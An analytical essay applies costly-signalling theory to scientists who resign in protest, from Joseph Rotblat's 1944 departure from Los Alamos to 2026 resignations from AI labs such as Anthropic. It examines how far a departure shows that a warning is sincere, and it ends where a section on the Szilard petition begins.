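# Leaving a Weapons Project or an AI Lab as a Costly Signal of Sincere Warning

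## What makes a departure a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief or quality because people who lack it would find the act too great a sacrifice. Economists developed the idea to explain how job applicants convince employers, and political scientists later used it to explain how governments convince their rivals. The idea also applies to a scientist who leaves a laboratory. Since the 1940s, a small number of people working on nuclear weapons, and more recently on artificial intelligence, have come to fear what they were building. Some resigned, some protested but kept their jobs, and some were forced out.

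An outsider who hears a warning from such a person has trouble judging both the danger and the speaker's motive. The danger is hard to check because most of the evidence is inside the organisation and takes training to interpret. The motive is also hard to check, as one recent resignation shows. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, announced his departure in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). That denial doesn't help an outsider judge his motive, because someone running a marketing stunt could write it just as easily as an honest person.

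Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether or not it is sincere. Sincerity here means only that the speaker believes the warning. Sincere people can be wrong, and whether their sincerity is evidence of the danger is a separate question. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used "signal" only for observable characteristics that a person can alter, such as education, and called those a person cannot alter, such as age, "indices". A resignation is a signal in this sense, but a dismissal mostly isn't, because somebody else decides on it.

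Some of the cases come from the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The others come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Name | Project | Year | Left, stayed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | Manhattan Project | 1944 | Left |
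| Leo Szilard | Manhattan Project | 1945 | Stayed, and organised a petition |
| Robert Oppenheimer | Manhattan Project, then government adviser on atomic energy | 1954 | Removed: lost his security clearance |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | 2023 | Left |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | Left |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 2024 | Left |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 2026 | Left |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | 2026 | Stayed, and endorsed Coxon's warning |

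### Exit, voice and talk that costs nothing

Coxon and Hubinger gave nearly the same warning within a day of each other, but Coxon was leaving his job and Hubinger stayed in his. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he agreed with Coxon's post in a reply. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also thought Anthropic was trying its best.

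The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard names for two responses to what an organisation does. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it by objecting, whether from inside or in public. His original cases were customers of declining firms and members of declining organisations, but in the preface to *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* he also listed the failure of unhappy top officials to resign over Vietnam among the puzzles his scheme had helped him with. Hirschman (1970) argued that Americans are fond of exit in general, having founded a country on it, yet those in public office show an "extreme reluctance" to resign in protest against policies they disagree with.

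An observer can learn more from voice than from exit. Hirschman's (1974) *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* described the information in voice as rich and detailed and contrasted it with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". A customer who stops buying reveals that something is wrong, but not what it is. Even that information can be lost if dissatisfied customers circulate among several equally unsatisfactory suppliers, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and none of them notices any discontent. Moves between frontier AI labs can hide researchers' discontent in the same way. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon had made the same move before he left the industry. Someone who only counted staff at either company would have seen ordinary turnover.

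In the departures that matter for a warning, the person nearly always leaves and also says why, and leaving is supposed to make the stated reasons more credible. The threat of leaving can also carry some weight. At a Stanford event in November 2026, Coxon claimed that the labs express insincere support for slowing down because they want to avoid a mass exodus of staff, as Grayson reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (2026). If he is right, employees who stay have influence because they could leave. Each one who does leave gives up his own share of that influence. Hirschman worried about this because the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and voice inside the organisation is weaker without them. A sincere person may therefore have a good reason to stay, which matters when an outsider tries to interpret someone's failure to resign.

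Insiders who warn without leaving can also convey information. How much cheap talk conveys depends mainly on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel first showed this with a model of an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), the political scientist Robert Trager summarises their finding that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. He also cites a later result by Marco Battaglini that a listener may be able to extract the full truth from several experts when the issue has several dimensions, which never happens when it has only one. Listeners can therefore learn more from several insiders answering several questions than from one insider repeating a single number.

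The alignment point applies to an employee who owns shares. If talk of world-ending power makes the company look more valuable, the employee profits from alarming people, and a listener who only wants to know the danger should discount the alarm. Coxon seems to have had this in mind when he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares was a sacrifice, but it also removed a reason to exaggerate, so what he said afterwards deserved a little more trust even apart from the sacrifice.

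Public talk can also be a costly signal. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argues that a state's "costless" threat can inform other states because it dangerously changes how they see the state that makes it. A state that threatens anyway is probably resolved. Hubinger's post is somewhat similar. Writing it cost him no money, but a senior employee who publicly denies that his employer has a plan changes how the employer sees him, and Hubinger could not have known for certain what would follow.

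### Spence's model and its two bounds

Spence wrote about hiring, where an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and must guess from what the applicant shows. In his worked example, members of Group I produce 1 unit of value for the employer and members of Group II produce 2. Anyone can acquire education, measured by a level y, and in this example education has no effect on productivity. Education to level y costs y for a member of Group I and y/2 for a member of Group II.

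Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least some threshold y* belongs to Group II, and that everyone below it belongs to Group I. He pays 2 to people at or above the threshold and 1 to the rest. Nobody will then choose a level between zero and y*, since that means paying for education without getting the higher wage, and nobody will go beyond y* either. Each applicant compares two options. A member of Group I stays at zero if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* must be greater than 1. A member of Group II acquires the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* must be less than 2. When the threshold lies between those bounds,

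1 < y* < 2,

the two groups sort themselves, and the employer finds his belief confirmed by the people he hires. Spence calls this a signalling equilibrium.

A resignation can take the place of the education. Let L be what a person loses by resigning, G what an insincere person stands to gain from the resignation, and A the largest loss a sincere person would accept. Then resignation separates sincere people from insincere ones only if

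G < L < A.

Suppose a researcher who resigns forfeits shares worth $1 million. An insincere researcher could expect $400,000 worth of fame and speaking fees from a dramatic exit, while a sincere one would give up as much as $3 million to stop taking part. Only the sincere researcher leaves, so a departure is strong evidence of sincerity. If the fame and fees rise to $1.5 million, both leave, and a departure no longer distinguishes them, even though each still forfeits $1 million. If the fame and fees stay at $400,000 but the forfeit rises to $5 million, neither leaves, and outsiders cannot tell whether the staff are frightened or content.

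This is why the size of a sacrifice alone is such weak evidence of sincerity. Within the range where the signal separates sincere people from insincere ones, a larger sacrifice improves the sorting "not one bit", in Spence's phrase, and only uses up resources. Real populations don't divide into two uniform groups, so a heavier loss will usually deter a few more pretenders. But the useful comparison is always between what the loss means to a sincere person and to an insincere one.

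Spence's critical assumption is that signalling costs are lower for people who have the quality in question. Forfeited shares are worth the same amount of money whether or not the person leaving is sincere, but Spence also counts psychic costs. For someone who thinks the work may end in catastrophe, staying has a psychic cost, and escaping it offsets part of the lost money. A person who really expects disaster by the end of the decade should also care less about wealth that arrives afterwards. Both effects make leaving a smaller sacrifice for the believer than for the pretender, and a departure is evidence of sincerity because of this difference, not because of how much it hurts.

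Savings, a job offer from elsewhere, or exhaustion can also make leaving easier, and none of these has any connection with sincerity. Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, kept the equity he had earned at his previous employer, OpenAI. Spence allowed for such differences, noting that random variation in costs stops the employer from distinguishing perfectly between people. He added in a footnote that the cost of a signal can track one quality and fail to track another. A resignation may be a rather poor way to tell who fears the technology, even if it is very good at showing who can't stand their manager.

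A signal needs a difference in costs to work, but Spence showed that this difference is not enough. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit would not set Group II apart from Group I, and three would cost Group II more than the higher wage is worth, so no threshold would work. Resignation is similarly lumpy because a person either resigns or stays. Vesting dates add another lump. Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, told Mills that employees there have to stay six months before their stock vests. Resigning three months later would have cost him less, though his fears might have been the same.

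The model also has equilibria in which the signal carries no information. In one of them, nobody acquires education because the employer treats applicants below the threshold as average, and the threshold is too high to be worth reaching even for Group II. (This happens when y* is greater than 2q, where q is the share of Group I in the population.) The employer never meets a highly educated applicant, so he never learns whether his belief about them is wrong. Outsiders could similarly believe for a long time that, for instance, only cranks would resign over safety, if resigning required so great a sacrifice that nobody did it.

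In another equilibrium everybody acquires the education, because the employer assumes that anyone without it is less productive. This can happen when y* is less than 1 − q, and the requirement is then stable even though it distinguishes no one. The same would be true of an industry in which every departing researcher published a farewell letter about human extinction. Readers would learn nothing from the letter, but they might wonder about the rare person who left without writing one.

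Spence's signallers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so the cost of the signal stands in for a track record. That fits resignations well, since few people have resigned in protest often enough to have one. The analogy is weaker for the audience, because Spence's employer hires repeatedly and eventually sees how productive each recruit is, while an outsider who hears a warning hardly ever finds out whether the person giving it believed it. Beliefs about what departures mean can therefore become badly wrong without being corrected, and people with opposite beliefs can each go on feeling confirmed.

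In the model, an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling" when he gets an education, and neither does a scientist who resigns. He may only want to stop doing the work. What an observer can infer from the resignation depends on who else would have resigned, whatever the scientist intended.

### How far a departure should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into numbers. Imagine 200 insiders who all give the same warning. Half of them believe it and half don't, so an observer who knows nothing more about a particular insider should put the probability of sincerity at 50%. Suppose that 30% of the sincere insiders would resign over the matter, and 3% of the insincere ones. Then 30 sincere people leave and 3 insincere people leave. Of the 33 departures, 30 are sincere:

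P(sincere | left) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.15 / 0.165 ≈ 91%.

Now suppose 15% of the insincere people leave for fame or an attractive new job. The sincere people behave as before and give up just as much. But 15 insincere people now leave alongside the 30 sincere ones, so the probability that any one departure is sincere falls to 30 out of 45, or 67%.

| Sincere who leave | Insincere who leave | Probability of sincerity, if the person leaves | Probability of sincerity, if the person stays |
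|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

How much a departure raises the odds of sincerity depends only on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere people leave. If 30% of sincere people and 3% of insincere people leave, a departure multiplies the odds of sincerity by ten. If the rates are 30% and 15%, it only doubles them. At 3% and 0.3%, departures would be ten times rarer in both groups, but each would still multiply the odds by ten, so rarity alone proves little. Hirschman's reluctant officials would have given the public strong evidence of their sincerity by resigning if insincere officials were even more reluctant to resign, and almost none if all officials were equally reluctant.

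Leaving raises the observer's estimate that a person is sincere from 50% to 91%, but staying lowers it only to 42%, because in this example most sincere people stay too. They have mortgages, or they think they can do more good inside, or they expect a worse person to take the job. Hubinger's continued employment is therefore only weak evidence against his sincerity. The argument "if they really believed it, they would quit" holds only if nearly all sincere people quit.

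An observer's conclusion also depends on how sincere they thought the insider was before the departure. Suppose a sincere insider is ten times as likely to leave as an insincere one. An observer who put the chance of sincerity at 10% would raise it to 53% after the departure, and one who started at 80% would raise it to 98%. The departure is equally strong evidence for both, but they may still disagree about whether to listen.

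Nobody has measured the 30% or the 3%, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The arithmetic is still useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether a particular resignation is evidence of sincerity may agree on how much the person lost but disagree on how many insincere people would have resigned on the same terms.

### Costs already paid and promises still to keep

So far the cost has been a loss the person takes on leaving. Political scientists distinguish this from a loss the person suffers only if they fail to carry out a threat or promise. James Fearon gave the two their usual names in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which asks how leaders can convince other states that they are serious. Leaders sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev notes that they bear these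 costs regardless of the outcome. Leaders tie hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public threat that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands.

The idea of tying one's own hands predates Fearon. Dan Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s sought a way for the United States to threaten war credibly over distant interests. Lisa Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) credits Fearon with clearly distinguishing commitment from signalling, which writers on international relations had often confused.

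Resigners both forfeit money and make public vows. Forfeited shares are a sunk cost, because the money is gone even if the person recants a week later. A vow mainly hurts the person who later breaks it. According to The Next Web, Coxon said that he was leaving the industry altogether. He lost little by saying so beyond the job he was already giving up. The vow would start to hurt him if he later joined another AI company, because every report of the move would quote it. The vow is therefore evidence about his future conduct, but it is evidence of his sincerity only to the extent that an insincere person would have expected to want another AI job and so would have avoided making the promise.

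Real acts usually involve both an immediate loss and a limit on later choices. Slantchev makes this argument about military moves, which cost money and also change what a state can do next, and he complains that theories that consider only the money have undervalued them. A resignation gives up salary and makes it awkward to come back. An observer who counts only the lost salary misses the difficulty of returning, and one who considers only the vow may forget that the person has not yet given anything up for it.

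A finer distinction helps classify the money that a resigner loses slowly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Kai Quek, 2020) points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on what the signaller does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost. Sunk costs fall now and are unconditional, and tied-hands costs fall later and are conditional. Quek adds instalment costs, which fall later and are unconditional, and reducible costs, which the signaller incurs now but can recover by following through. His example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, as opposed to the price of building it.

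For a researcher who leaves a frontier lab, years of lower pay are a cost incurred in instalments. They may well add up to more than the forfeited shares, but a headline about the equity will leave them out. Quek warns that some instalments are uncertain because the signaller may be able to stop incurring them. A researcher can do this by taking another well-paid job in the field, so observers who credit him in advance with a lifetime of lost earnings are trusting him not to take one. A public vow to leave the industry helps because it makes going back more embarrassing. Quek makes the corresponding point about states, whose uncertain instalments may need a tied-hands commitment to support them.

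Reducible costs are harder to apply to departures. In Quek's setting, a state can recover the cost only by carrying out its threat, so the chance of recovery makes the threat more believable. Similarly, a former employee who gives up a salary and later earns a living from lectures and donations as a critic of AI recovers his loss only if he keeps warning. An observer can therefore be more confident that he will persist, but less confident about his motives.

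### Three conditions

A departure is a costly signal of sincerity only if the person faces a real loss when choosing to leave, observers can see that loss, and no hidden benefit offsets it.

The timing in the first condition excludes unexpected losses. If a scientist objects to a project, expects no trouble and then loses his career, he never weighed that loss against his convictions, so it can't have filtered out the insincere. An imposed cost, which others inflict through, for example, a dismissal or a revoked clearance, counts only to the extent that the person foresaw it and went ahead. A foreseen one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million is a cost of roughly $100,000 at the time of speaking, even if the person later loses the whole million. A chosen cost, which the dissenter could have avoided but accepted, is easier to interpret. Vesting dates matter for the same reason. Employees keep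 their vested shares when they leave, so they give up only those that have not yet vested. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

What a person said or wrote before leaving is better evidence of the belief that caused the departure than anything he says in interviews afterwards. People who have sacrificed a lot for a decision tend to grow more convinced that it was right. Hirschman described this in emigrants, for whom leaving home was such a sacrifice that the old country came to seem "more abominable than ever". The same may happen to someone who has given up a career over a danger. He would still be sincere, but his estimate of the danger a year later could be partly a result of that sacrifice.

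The second condition, visibility, covers both the loss and the reason for it. An observer who sees a resignation but doesn't know the reason can infer discontent, but not its cause. One who hears the reason but doesn't know about the loss has only cheap talk to go on. Even in a very public case, knowledge of the loss can depend on the word of the person who left. Newspapers learned that Coxon had left two months before his shares would vest because he told a reporter, so the evidence for his sacrifice began as a statement by the man whose sincerity was in question. The claim is still more than ordinary talk, since Anthropic has the records and could have contradicted him, and a liar would have had to consider that.

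The third condition is the hardest to check because benefits take many forms, the most obvious being money. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon left. The founders may have been entirely sincere about safety, but their departure is weak evidence of it, since people who wanted only to build a valuable company had reason to do the same. Coxon's remaining OpenAI shares raise a smaller version of the problem, because bad news for Anthropic could benefit its chief rival. He attacked both companies by name, which makes that motive implausible, but an observer needs to know about the shares to consider it.

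Protest can also be rewarding in itself. Hirschman admitted that he had at first treated voice as something people do reluctantly and at some cost. The wave of demonstrations after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 changed his mind. He concluded that people sometimes find taking part in a public cause so fulfilling that the cost becomes a benefit. Whether this weakens the signal depends on who gets the benefit. If only people who care about the cause find protest fulfilling, the cost falls for the sincere alone, and the signal separates them from pretenders even better. But attention that anyone would enjoy lowers the cost for pretenders too. MPR News put the overnight audience for Coxon's posts at more than 100 million people, and almost anyone would value attention on that scale. He could hardly have counted on it, though, and the strength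 of the signal depends on the reward a person expects when deciding.

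## A departure whose reason was kept secret: Joseph Rotblat

Coxon publicly explained why he left. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in December 1944. His colleagues gave him a party, and the only reason they heard was that he was worried about his wife. Forty years later, he wrote that he had left because Germany had no bomb project, so he no longer had a reason to work on one. His case tests how much observers can learn from a departure when they don't know the reason for it.

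### From Liverpool to Los Alamos and back

Rotblat was a Polish Jew who began his career in Warsaw. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he recalled that the idea of a bomb came to him in February 1939, after his experiments showed that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more atoms, and by his calculation the process could take less than a microsecond. He thought scientists should not work on weapons, and he tried to forget the idea. He changed his mind after Germany conquered Poland that September. He reasoned that if Hitler might get the bomb, the Allies needed one too, so that the threat of retaliation would keep anyone from using it. He started experiments at Liverpool University under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and early in 1944 he followed Chadwick to Los Alamos with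 the British team.

The main source for what happened there is his 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from that essay, Rotblat described a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally that was losing thousands of soldiers every day in the fight against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, added to his unease by sometimes staying to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

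The war in Europe was moving faster than the work on the bomb. Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to go back to Britain. Chadwick took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, and learned that security agents had compiled a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy. He supposedly planned to return to England, then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

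Rotblat admitted that there was "a grain of truth" in the dossier. He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe for a purpose he called altruistic, and although he had Chadwick's permission, the meetings broke a security regulation. But the agents had put dates on the conversations they reported, and he could show that many of them were invented. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anybody why he was leaving. According to a 2005 article in The New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with Rotblat, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He and Chadwick settled on a cover story about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland in 1939 because she was too ill to travel. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters, which Chadwick had helped him put on the train from Washington to New York, never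 arrived.

### An exit that warned nobody

By Rotblat's own account, two people knew in 1944 why he was leaving. Chadwick disagreed with him, and de Silva wanted the reason kept quiet. Rotblat said goodbye to Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, without discussing it. For everyone else, his departure was even less informative than Hirschman's silent exit, because it came with a misleading explanation.

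The order of silence also kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues that Germany was not building a bomb, which he would have had to do to explain his departure. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason many of them were there. Wellerstein (2012) discussed Rotblat's story in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, and Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, commented there that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure to keep the scientists working. A contract that stops a departing AI researcher from criticising the company has a similar effect, though the penalty is financial.

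The security officers already suspected Rotblat, a foreigner who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and they wrongly took his request to leave as further evidence of espionage.

Even if Rotblat had made his reason public, his departure would have been a rather weak signal, because he lost little at the time. His larger losses came later or were caused by other people.

| What he lost | When | Did he choose the loss? |
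|---|---|---|
| His place on the bomb project | 1944 | Yes |
| The freedom to explain why he left | 1944 | No, security officers insisted on silence |
| His box of notes and letters | 1944 | No, it disappeared on the way |
| Entry to the United States | Until 1964 | No, it followed from the spying accusation |
| His career in nuclear physics | 1950 | Yes, but more than five years after he left |
| Fellowship of the Royal Society | Until 1995 | Partly, since Chadwick had warned him |

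Rotblat kept his profession and his patron, Chadwick, after leaving the Manhattan Project. *Joseph Rotblat's return to Liverpool University* (Underwood, 2011) lists a memo on nuclear research that he wrote in February 1945, within weeks of returning, and plans for cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator) at Liverpool and Cambridge. Over the next five years he worked on an upgraded cyclotron and chaired two expert panels. *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, by his biographer Brown (2025), quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" of having him back, since nobody in England knew more about cyclotrons.

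A physicist with no scruples might also have wanted to leave in Rotblat's circumstances. Philosophy of Science Portal's *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008) reprints an obituary by the journalist Brian Cathcart, who wrote that Rotblat sometimes complained of having nothing to do at Los Alamos, had given notice that he wanted to return to Poland as soon as possible, and badly wanted to look for his wife. The cover story was believable because it was partly true. In the terms of the earlier model, the loss was too small, and the private benefits too large, for his departure to distinguish someone who left out of conscience from someone who was homesick.

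The accusation of spying is the exception, since it was frightening to face in wartime. But Rotblat doesn't seem to have expected it, so it is weak evidence of his sincerity. Chadwick had predicted only that the Americans would make things unpleasant. Rotblat did persist after he heard about the dossier, which is some evidence of sincerity, although withdrawing his request would not have gotten rid of the dossier.

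### Forty years of silence

Wellerstein found that the story apparently did not become public until the 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, Rotblat confirmed that he had not wanted to talk about this part of his life. He said he wrote the essay only because the *Bulletin*'s editors asked, and one of them, John Holdren, would do him a favour only if he agreed. Sherwin, who in 1975 had published a history of the decision to use the bomb, was embarrassed to find how much of Rotblat's story he had missed.

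Rotblat may have told people privately. He thought he might have mentioned Groves's remark to Martin Deutsch, a colleague at Los Alamos, and he felt free to discuss such things once he was back in Britain. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article from "many years ago" in which he described himself as increasingly "disillusioned and unhappy" with the work, but the article is undated, so it can't show that he gave this account before 1985. De Silva's order explains why he said nothing in 1944, but it hardly explains why he left his reason out of his constant public criticism of nuclear weapons over the next forty years.

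Rotblat's long silence can be read in his favour, since a campaigner who wanted to benefit from a noble resignation would surely have used it earlier, when it could have won him a hearing. But a motive reported in 1985 is weaker evidence than one stated in 1944. By 1985 he had spent decades opposing the bomb, and a departure on moral grounds suited that life so well that he might have come to remember it as simpler than it was. He also no longer risked arrest by telling the story. A letter from the autumn of 1944 giving his reasons would be stronger evidence than all the later interviews together, because the interviews only repeat his own memory. The 1945 correspondence that Underwood summarises is mostly about his relatives, his naturalisation and a possible return to Poland.

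### How far to trust his memory

Some of Rotblat's details are wrong, or at least doubtful. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Norris found an entry in Groves's appointment book that puts him in Washington on 25 February, apparently still on his way there. The box is harder to explain. Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents in it and never got it back, yet the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with some aspects of his account. But the dossier certainly existed. FBI agents were still following it up in 1950, when they traced his Santa Fe friend to California and she denied the story.

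The argument over Rotblat's memory has centred on the dinner with Groves, which the historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether he had remembered accurately. Brown suggested that Groves might have made the remark to test the loyalty of a Pole he had admitted to the project as a special exception. Bernstein replied in a letter that this interpretation "cannot be dismissed", though he wasn't prepared to embrace it. Groves certainly held the opinion Rotblat attributed to him. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he had no illusion "but that Russia was our enemy", and that he had run the project on that basis.

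That testimony makes the remark plausible, but it can't show that Groves made it over dinner in March 1944. The testimony had also been in print for years before Rotblat wrote his essay, so it could have coloured his memory. Rotblat's wording also varied. In the essay, subduing the Soviets is the real purpose of the bomb, but in the interview with Sherwin it is only one purpose, which is much less startling for a general to say.

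His motive doesn't depend much on the dinner. Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after it. Rotblat explained that he still couldn't rule out a German shortcut to the bomb, and in his e-mails of 2005 he said that the remark had shocked him but that he left because of the news about Germany. That fits the reason he gave for joining and explains the delay.

Brown raises a more serious difficulty. As Wellerstein reports it, he argues that Rotblat "was actually pushed out". Groves had reluctantly accepted some French scientists, who worked in Canada. After the liberation of France, they wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. The resulting quarrel gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. If that is the whole explanation, Rotblat didn't make a sacrifice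 for his beliefs.

How clearly Rotblat's departure was a resignation depends largely on when he asked to go. Wellerstein dates the French quarrel to December 1944. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick had brought him the news about Germany in October, and he held to that date when Sherwin objected that the Allied mission sent to investigate the German project had not yet found its evidence. His memory is the only source for the October date. If he was right, he asked to leave before the quarrel, which might explain why Chadwick let him go but not why he asked. If the news reached him only after Groves was convinced, around the beginning of December, the request, the dossier and the quarrel all fall within about three weeks, and it is very hard to tell whether he resigned or was removed.

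Rotblat wrote in the essay that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" and that this did not make them unimportant. Brown concluded in 2025 that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble", which seems about right. Rotblat probably objected to the work and probably also wanted to find his wife, and Chadwick may have had his own reasons for agreeing. An outsider who accepts all of this still doesn't know whether the objection alone would have made Rotblat leave.

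### What the rest of his life adds

Rotblat learned in 1945 that his wife had not survived. The bombing of Hiroshima that August appalled him, and he began to campaign. According to Underwood's biography, *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons. Left-wing physicists opposed the moratorium most fiercely, because it would have left the United States with a monopoly. He also concluded that his original argument for working on the bomb had been mistaken, since Hitler would have used one whatever the consequences. Yet by Brown's account, as Wellerstein reports it, he kept teaching nuclear physics for several years to people he knew would join the British weapons programme.

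Rotblat made his clearest sacrifice in 1950, when he moved to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London to work on the medical uses of radiation. Old colleagues told him he was mad. Finney's *Joseph Rotblat* confirms that Chadwick tried hard to dissuade him. Rotblat told Brown in 1994 that Chadwick's last argument was that he was close to being elected a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and never would be if he went to the hospital. He went anyway, and the Society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86, and then only because the physicist Rudolf Peierls had taken up his case.

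Here, unlike in 1944, he knew the cost in advance and could have avoided it. Other costs followed in what Quek would call instalments. The United States kept him out until 1964, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat*. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in which leading scientists warned that nuclear war could destroy humanity, and in 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. British officials at first suspected the conferences of being a Communist front. He put up with "a stream of condescending insults" from politicians and commentators, according to Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012). He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, which was a very large reward, but nobody choosing a career in 1950 could have planned on it.

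Rotblat's later life is strong evidence that he sincerely feared nuclear weapons from 1945 onwards, but much weaker evidence about why he left in December 1944. He could have gone home purely for his wife's sake, been horrified by Hiroshima, and lived exactly the same life afterwards. Several Manhattan Project veterans who had stayed until the end also took part in Pugwash.

### Those who stayed and those who never joined

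Rotblat wondered for the rest of his life why so few of his colleagues had also left the project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed with him that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all three groups had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

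In the 1998 interview he added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed some minds, and that war makes people abandon their moral values. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) gives a simpler explanation from Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, who said ruefully that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Rotblat compiled this list himself from conversations before and long after his departure, because he couldn't ask anybody at the time. If it is roughly accurate, though, it supports the earlier point that staying is weak evidence of what a person believes. The people who feared for their careers shared his conclusion, but a colleague watching them work couldn't have told them apart from people who were indifferent. Ignorance of the news about Germany doesn't explain much about why people stayed either,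 since the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and everyone at Los Alamos knew of the surrender.

A few physicists avoided the problem by refusing to have anything to do with the project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Lise Meitner and Max Born among them. Meitner, an Austrian exile in Sweden, had helped explain nuclear fission. Ludwik Wertenstein, Rotblat's old professor in Warsaw, told Rotblat in August 1939 that he would not work on such a weapon himself, but he declined to advise him.

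Refusal and departure are evidence of different beliefs. Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb project, so an observer could have inferred mainly that the original justification had lapsed. He wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose again. Meitner refused while a German bomb still seemed possible, and if she refused on principle, she objected to the weapon itself. But someone who refuses has no inside knowledge to pass on, and a refusal is even harder for outsiders to see than a departure, because they can't distinguish a physicist who turned down an offer from one who never got one unless the physicist or the recruiter mentions it.

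Writers often describe Rotblat as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. Holdren, the editor who persuaded Rotblat to write the essay, makes that claim about the whole British and American project in *Retrospective*. The summary of GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* (1986) goes further and calls him the only scientist ever to quit. The article in The New York Review of Books qualifies the claim with "as far as I know". Cathcart wrote that he was one of only two scientists to leave Los Alamos in this way, without naming the other. At most, one can safely call Rotblat the only well-known case, and he became well known because he eventually talked. If another scientist had left over the same doubts and obeyed the same order to keep the reason secret, the records would have attributed his departure to family worries.

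## Protesting without leaving: the Szilard petition and letters from AI staff

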